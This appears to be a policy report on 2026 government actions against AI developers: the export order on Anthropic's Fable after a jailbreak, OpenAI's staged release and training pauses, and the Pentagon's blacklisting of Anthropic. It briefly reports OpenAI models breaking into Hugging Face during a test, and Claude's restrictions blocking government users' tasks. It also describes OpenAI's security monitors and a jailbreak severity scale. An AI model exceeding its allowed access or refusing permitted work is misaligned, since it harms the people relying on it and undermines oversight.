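Officials initially wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. No developer knows how to build those, and by 16 June the talks had stalled. Later that week, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a more achievable goal, a way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

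Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It had recently filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that investors would be wary of a company whose best product the government could switch off. Moving to another cloud provider would not have helped, because the order applied to Anthropic wherever it ran the models.

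On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable in place. Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government had approved everyone who would use it.

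Four days later Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models. According to DW, his letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

### What Anthropic changed

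Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

A determined attacker can try more than once. If 1 per cent of attempts succeeded and each were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

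That overstates the danger, since Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which helps it spot people who repeatedly try to get such answers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it is less clear why Fable had to be taken down on 12 June. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

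Anthropic made four broader commitments. It acknowledged that they mixed existing work with new proposals but did not label every item as one or the other, so the division below is partly based on what it had described elsewhere.

| Commitment | Existing practice | What appears to be new |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Nearly two years of work with the government on testing before release, including tests of Fable's safeguards | Expanded access to some models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff assigned to help the testers |
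| Information sharing | Publishing reports on how people misuse its models | Giving the government those reports early, notifying it of serious jailbreaks, and joining a federal clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Joint research | Some joint work on AI security | Dedicated teams and a "significant" allocation of computing power |
| A common standard | No agreed standard for the industry | Helping to write a voluntary one and contributing tests and tools |

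These promises could matter more than the classifier because they apply to future models. But the announcement does not specify how many weeks of early access the government will get or how much computing power is "significant", so it would be hard to prove that Anthropic had broken the promises.

Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, a jailbreak's severity depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale might have prevented much of the argument over Fable, since Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about how serious Amazon's finding was.

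### Export law and online access

The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence for a product if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

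Neither had been used this way before. A person who uses Fable online sends it text and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on a server. In its opinions on cloud computing, BIS had held that remote use of software was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. Members of Congress had proposed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests they thought BIS had none. Even the Diffusion Rule would have controlled only the weights of advanced models. When BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in November 2026, it published a rule and invited comments.

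The letter was also unusually broad. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department normally uses such letters to restrict dealings with specific buyers, but this one covered every foreigner. A Chinese or Russian agent can open an account from anywhere, much as chip smugglers order through companies in third countries. The government could cite that risk to defend the letter's breadth, but the risk is a reason to check users more carefully everywhere. It hardly explains requiring a licence for users such as a Canadian lawyer.

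On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the is-informed letter and did not need to, because such letters do not go through the same process as licences. His answer doesn't settle whether the 2018 law required a separate process for the controls themselves.

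No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a US company building Fable into its legal software, sued on 23 June because the order had cut off its developers in Canada. It argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case after the restrictions ended, as its lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also raise free-speech problems. Until a judge rejects the department's legal theory, the department can still use it against another model.

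### Voluntary testing with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualified.

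The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, but it does not rule out a licence requirement under another law, so the June letter did not strictly contradict it. Even so, a developer that had read the order could reasonably have expected an invitation to cooperate before an ultimatum.

According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told the House committee that BIS had ways to restrict the models of any developer that ignored the order's voluntary route. The letter's most lasting effect may be that developers who would have refused a 30-day test in May now have to consider that refusing might lead to a shutdown.

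The European Commission can also demand access to a model, but the AI Act sets out its powers publicly. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that the American threshold is secret, so nobody outside the process can judge whether officials apply it fairly.

### The government's case

Officials blamed Anthropic for the order. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused", according to the Miami Herald. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

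Officials also had some reason to act before they knew everything. Anthropic had said since April that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, remarked that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition. Fable was a model like Mythos behind a set of filters, and a company with a large stake in Anthropic's success had just got past one of them. Officials could not find out in an afternoon whether the gap was as small as Anthropic believed. Waiting might let attackers use Fable against a bank or hospital, whereas an unnecessary shutdown could be reversed.

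Trust between the government and Anthropic was already low. The government had approved 111 organisations to get an earlier version of Mythos, but Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

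If the Post is right, Amazon's report was more the trigger for the order than the underlying reason. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. The letter, seen by Reuters, cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

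One official told Axios that they had restricted only one company because no other model had passed the level of ability set by Mythos, and that any model that did would need to go through the administration first. The treatment of OpenAI two weeks later fits that explanation.

### Was the demand worth making?

Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak added nothing to what attackers could already do. It reviewed the flaws described in Amazon's report and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also identify them. Eight other models could write the same demonstration of an exploit. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to Anthropic could not affect.

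Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented Legion.

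The comparison shows that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable, but not whether the jailbreak would have let Fable find harder flaws that those models would miss. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The government may have had evidence to the contrary, but it has not published any.

If Anthropic is right, the new classifier did little for public safety, because attackers could get the same help from another model. Meanwhile, programmers and defenders got more refusals. The early-access commitments are easier to justify, because government testers might find a serious jailbreak in the next model before anyone else does.

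Because the government gave no public reasons, the order was also less useful as a rule for other developers. OpenAI and Google could not learn from the letter how severe a jailbreak had to be to prompt such an order, or how quickly they would have to fix one, as they could have from a published standard. The secrecy also encouraged suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted in a separate dispute. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, called the approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. He pointed out that the same bureau was allowing advanced chips to go to China in return for a share of the money.

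The demand still worked, unlike most demands from suppliers and foreign governments. The government could impose a loss within hours, had its own testers, and lifted the restrictions once Anthropic had satisfied it. It succeeded without a clear legal basis largely because Anthropic could not sustain months offline while a court decided.

### OpenAI's staged release

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, the first such request to an American developer before a model's release.

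OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it opened the model to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI proposed names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI described the step as voluntary, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from people defending their systems.

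Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a general release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and that the company planned the release for 9 July. The request thus delayed general access by about two weeks. OpenAI continued testing the model in the meantime, but there is no public evidence that the government made it change a safeguard. OpenAI had already used 700,000 GPU hours on automated attempts to break its own protections before the limited release.

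OpenAI had good reason to say yes, because a rival had just lost its two best models for refusing a similar request, and a preview for selected customers was far less damaging than a shutdown. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had described the government's methods as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Companies excluded from the list of approved customers had no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to.

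### Pauses that no supplier demanded

Later in the year, both developers slowed their own work, and neither said that a supplier or government had demanded it. In July, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet until it had made them more secure. Its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

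OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a longer pause. The company had halted reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

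OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring continuously uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches, much more than one additional classifier would.

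On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident preceded the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He considered six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects that included alignment.

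These steps affected training and internal security, which the June order barely touched. Outside influence may have played a part, since the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic and the government had shown in June how quickly it could act. But the reasons both companies gave were about their own models and safeguards.

Outsiders have less assurance about the pauses than about Fable's new classifier, which CAISI tested. OpenAI decided for itself that two weeks had been long enough, and Anthropic will decide in January whether its security is good enough to start training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, welcomed the early slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

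## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In February 2026, less than four months before the export order on Fable, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic loosen its limits and allow Claude to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The Pentagon was a customer, so it threatened to stop buying, and then tried to stop its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic kept both limits, and the Pentagon began moving its classified work to other developers.

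### A military contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", as Biddle found in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

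Anthropic already gave the military looser terms than it gave the public. Military users could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for the two forbidden purposes. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a whistleblower or the press.

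In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction, and Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts, which left little room for a compromise.

### Who should set the limits

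Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. That is a judgment about safety, which better models or tests could change. It argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a standard for surveillance.

The Pentagon replied that military decisions belong to officials who answer to the public. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the immediate disagreement was about who would decide on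 later uses.

Two episodes made the Pentagon's worry more concrete. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had proposed in December that officials call it in real time for permission to make an exception, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

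### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He also said the Defense Production Act could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

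Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label on X. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

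The formal designation followed on 3 March. No American company had received the label before, according to Quartz (2026). Michael had just written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each separately. Petitions under the 2018 law go to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), as Hickey explained on the legal website Lawfare. Anthropic challenged the designation under the older law in a San Francisco trial court, along with Trump's order and the ban on contractors. It filed both cases on 9 March.

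| | Section 3252, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also covers a person who may "manipulate" a product |
| Contracts within reach | Defense Department | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Court | San Francisco trial court | D.C. Circuit |
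| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won 2–1 on 25 September |

The description of each law's reach comes from Lawfare, which called the power to exclude a supplier rarely used.

### San Francisco: punishment for speaking out

Judge Rita Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March, less than a month after Trump's order. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to switch lawfully to another developer.

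In August the judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, which did not cover Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included Hegseth's post accusing the company of "arrogance". The government conceded that no statute allowed him to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

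The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote instead about the risk from future updates. Anthropic had shown that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. Lin added that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it.

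### Washington: what Anthropic does, not why

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company and judges managing military technology during a conflict.

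Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled for the Pentagon in September. They held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On their reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and a refusal could deny the military a function it needs. They considered Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch irrelevant because the military could not use systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train.

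The majority had some evidence that refusals could be a practical problem. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin examined one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem.

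Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious functions, so she read the word as meaning deliberate, deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

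Her objection is serious because the majority's reading has no obvious limit. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in that respect than other models. A secretary could therefore apply the label to almost any developer, and would in practice choose one that had said no to the Pentagon.

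The two courts can define a supply-chain risk differently without contradicting each other, because the statutes differ. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Their findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, while Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

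Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors build or run. But the Pentagon cannot forbid an aircraft maker from using Claude for unrelated commercial work, and other agencies cannot carry out Trump's general ban.

### The appeals

The Pentagon treated the label as valid even between the two rulings. A week after Lin's decision, Michael wrote that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force. Vincent reported on 11 September that the military had nearly finished switching away from Anthropic (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

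On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, as Vincent reported for DefenseScoop on 21 October.

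The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also expected to appeal against Lin's August decision, but it is unclear whether the government has done so.

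### What refusing cost Anthropic

There is no sign that Anthropic has changed either limit. It had dropped most of its other military restrictions during the negotiations, so the Pentagon appears to have gained more from ordinary bargaining than from the blacklisting.

The contract itself was a small part of Anthropic's business. In February 2026 the company announced that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, the contract's share would have been

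$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7 per cent.

Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that this share would have shrunk within months. Even the immediate loss is uncertain, because the Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued before Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

The pressure on other customers potentially cost Anthropic far more. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* also reported that private companies were starting to move away.

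Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, they would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This was a forecast, and Anthropic had reason to emphasise the danger because it was seeking an injunction. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic made the stronger claim that the designation has already cost it billions, but no public breakdown supports that figure.

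The blacklisting did not deter investors for long, and a later funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. When the government cited the rising valuation, Lin answered that her injunction had held off most of the harm. Some agencies also remained interested in Anthropic's products. According to press reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos by April, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

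### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The part of the agreement it published allowed use for "all lawful purposes". It ruled out letting the AI direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. In March, after criticism, OpenAI said the two sides had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the deal's safety arrangements "safety theater".

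Anthropic's limit on weapons would still apply if the Pentagon changed its policy, whereas OpenAI's published wording would allow whatever the new policy allowed. OpenAI could still influence how its models behaved, but its contract gave it less ground to object.

xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard earlier in February. Less is known about the detailed terms that it and Google agreed to for classified work. Biddle obtained OpenAI's contract for classified networks through a lawsuit, but in September was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents. A companion article in The Intercept carries the headline that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI "designed to rarely say no". Such a request would affect the model's own refusals as well as the contract.

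Anthropic's refusal therefore protected its own limits but gave the Pentagon little reason to accept similar limits from other developers. Michael also wants to avoid depending on one supplier. "Never again will we be single-threaded with any one model," he said in May, as quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Several models are already approved for classified systems, so the Pentagon could take much less than six months to drop the next developer that refuses.

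### When a customer can dictate terms

A customer that buys less than 1 per cent of a developer's output has little leverage by itself. The developer may be able to sell the freed computing power to someone else, as Anthropic probably could in a year when it was short of capacity. The Pentagon's threat became serious because other buyers might also drop Anthropic. Even if "multiple billions" meant only $2 billion, losing them would have meant a loss 20 times the yearly value of the Pentagon contract.

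Hegseth tried to impose on military contractors the kind of joint refusal that garment brands in Bangladesh had agreed to by contract. The military has so many contractors that Anthropic would have lost customers across the economy if they had obeyed. But the order had no legal basis, and Lin suspended it after 27 days. If she had waited a year, contractors would have had time to replace Claude, and Anthropic might have had to reconsider. The June export order put Anthropic under much greater pressure because it cut off every user of two models at once, and no court stopped it.

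A large buyer can also demand more caution. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, so the company had to meet the military's security requirements to get that business. The Pentagon could also refuse to buy from a developer that won't let outsiders test its models. It would not need a supply-chain label to do that, since even Lin agreed that it may choose its suppliers. Another Lawfare article argues that a future president should have the same freedom to drop xAI if, for instance, the company refused to support civil rights enforcement.

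For now, the 2018 law is more useful to a secretary who wants fewer restrictions on models than to one who wants stronger safeguards, because under the D.C. Circuit's reading a model's restrictions can themselves be the risk. The law could plausibly cover a developer whose security was so poor that a foreign agent might tamper with its models, since it applies to sabotage by "any person". A developer that never tested whether its chatbot would help make biological weapons would be harder to exclude, because the law protects the government's systems and not the public.
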